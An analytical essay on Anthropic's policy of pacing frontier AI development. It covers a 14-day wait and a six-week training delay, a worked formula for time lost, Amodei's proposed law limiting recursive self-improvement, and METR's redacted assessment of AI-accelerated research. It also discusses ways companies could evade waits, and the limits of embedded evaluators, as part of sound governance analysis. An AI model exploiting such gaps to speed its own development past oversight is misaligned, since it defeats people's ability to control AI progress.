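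Anthropic's policy lets either observed or expected acceleration count. This is sensible because a company that waits until the acceleration is obvious may have too little time to prepare. But outsiders can't check an unpublished expectation. Anthropic could publish a dated forecast of its next model's index score, so that people can later compare it with the actual score.

Meeting the threshold did not require the company to stop anything. According to thezvi, the policy lets senior executives and the board either veto or approve large advances in capability.

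The 14-day wait is also a judgement. Whenever a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic's researchers can use it immediately for safety and security work, but must wait two weeks before using it to develop more capable models. Amodei calls this an experiment, and no published measurement supports 14 days over seven or 30.

METR's result had a clearer effect on people outside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and several other forecasters updated their timelines after the report.

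### How much time a delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project also estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the delay's length. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors can still train their own models.

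Amodei argues that six weeks is "substantial" for a company whose US rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. He could be right that the delay hurts Anthropic substantially even if the forecasters are right that it does little for everyone else. The forecasters' estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. The extra weeks could be very valuable if they prevent someone from stealing the next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

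Similar reasoning applies to the 14-day wait, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose research runs at speed a with the old model and b with the new one, and depends on nothing else. After a wait of W days, the researchers are behind by (b − a) × W days' worth of work, measured at the speed of research without AI. Dividing by the new speed gives the time lost:

time lost = W × (1 − a ÷ b)

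With some invented speeds, the formula gives these results:

| Speed with the old model → new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 → 1.9 | 1.5 days | 6 days | 9.5 days |
| 2 → 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 → 10 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A wait therefore slows research only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when a model is a big jump. This suits a rule intended to prevent a runaway process. In practice, research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so a faster assistant would speed it up less and the wait would slow it less.

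The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and by the formula above probably much less. Häggström wants the companies to stop. Someone who expects the dangerous level to be many years away could see no need to wait at all, so the disagreement is mainly about how close the danger is.

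### Amodei's plan for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. The essay came out about six weeks before the January 2027 date by which Anthropic had promised to make a proposal on pace or explain why it wasn't making one.

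Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises a proposed law that would apply only to frontier companies. They would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model, started using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

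The speed limit would start as a 60-to-90-day wait, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the limit to the "control rod" of a nuclear reactor.

METR's assessment describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Under a 90-day wait, the July model could not have joined capabilities research until October. By then, Anthropic had finished or nearly finished training two successors. But the rule might not have applied to any of these models, because Amodei doesn't say how much better a model has to be to count as "much more capable." A company could avoid the wait by releasing improvements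 internally in steps too small to trigger it. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its wait.

To limit the pace, Amodei would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute and would let an agency set the thresholds. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier well enough, though he prefers "pacing" to a "pause," according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. METR's interval for the index is too wide for a legal limit because it doesn't settle whether progress has doubled. Its task-length estimates were also too wide for a legal limit.

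Some lawmakers consider the whole approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and replied to Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei considers a pause infeasible because authoritarian states might get ahead, and undesirable because he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this, or say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

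### Preparing under uncertainty

Fist and Khan point out that slower AI progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, so they want the government to begin with "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. The Institute for Progress proposes agreeing on thresholds in advance and having companies shift resources if they cross them.

A hypothetical company devotes 6% of its research computing to safety. It agrees in advance to raise this to 20% if outside evaluators find that its models are improving more than twice as fast as in 2025, and to return to 6% if the pace falls. This agreement spares everyone from negotiating during an emergency if the alarming forecasts are right, and the company loses almost nothing if they are wrong, because it never crosses the threshold.

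A shift of resources puts more people and computers to work on the problem, whereas Amodei's wait holds back a new model for a fixed period, whatever the company achieves during it. Anthropic has already shifted some resources voluntarily. Mathur reports that it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

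Both approaches depend on distinguishing safety work from capabilities work. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either, and a company with a quota to meet would have a reason to call it safety work. The embedded evaluators could review a sample of projects to see whether the labels are fair.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a leading company wants rules that will protect it from competitors, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics had said much the same about the July letter. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that all the signatories he knew were sincere. That may well be true, but a company can still benefit from rules it sincerely proposes.

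Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, so it would be a poor way to keep start-ups out. Its effect on larger companies would depend on which models had to wait. If the wait applied only to models that advance the whole industry's frontier, it would mostly slow the leading company, and rivals could catch up. If it applied to any model much better than the same company's previous one, it would also slow the companies trying to catch up, and Sacks would have a stronger case. Anthropic's voluntary wait covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities," but Amodei's outline of the law leaves open which of these rules would apply.

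Anthropic has other commercial reasons to want a rule that binds everyone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the October filing as Anthropic telling investors that automated AI research is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position would want its competitors to slow down too, even if it had good reasons for slowing down itself, so asking for such a rule doesn't reveal its motive.

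Another objection is that existing liability law should be enough, because companies already have to pay for harm they cause carelessly. Amodei wants to keep that liability, even for companies that comply with the new law, but doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. I think he is right about the largest risks, since a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

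### Relying on evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It included a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

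Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a fair reason to withhold the methods behind the acceleration. It is a less convincing reason to withhold evidence that would show how large the acceleration is without showing how to achieve it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of that kind.

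Outsiders can't fully reproduce the benchmark trend either, because only Anthropic and its invited evaluators can test the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), six METR staff are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic, an arrangement that falls far short of the independence required of bank examiners. A company can withdraw access from an evaluator it dislikes, and that possibility could influence even a scrupulous evaluator.

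Amodei proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, as in banking supervision. A government examiner could read the unredacted evidence, keep it secret and act on it. That would be enough for a regulator's decision, but not for Congress, which has to decide whether to pass the law and has seen only the redacted version. Anthropic could give a second group of evaluators the same data and have them reach their own estimate before seeing METR's. It could also set a date for publishing the redacted passages, perhaps a year later, when competitors would learn less from them.
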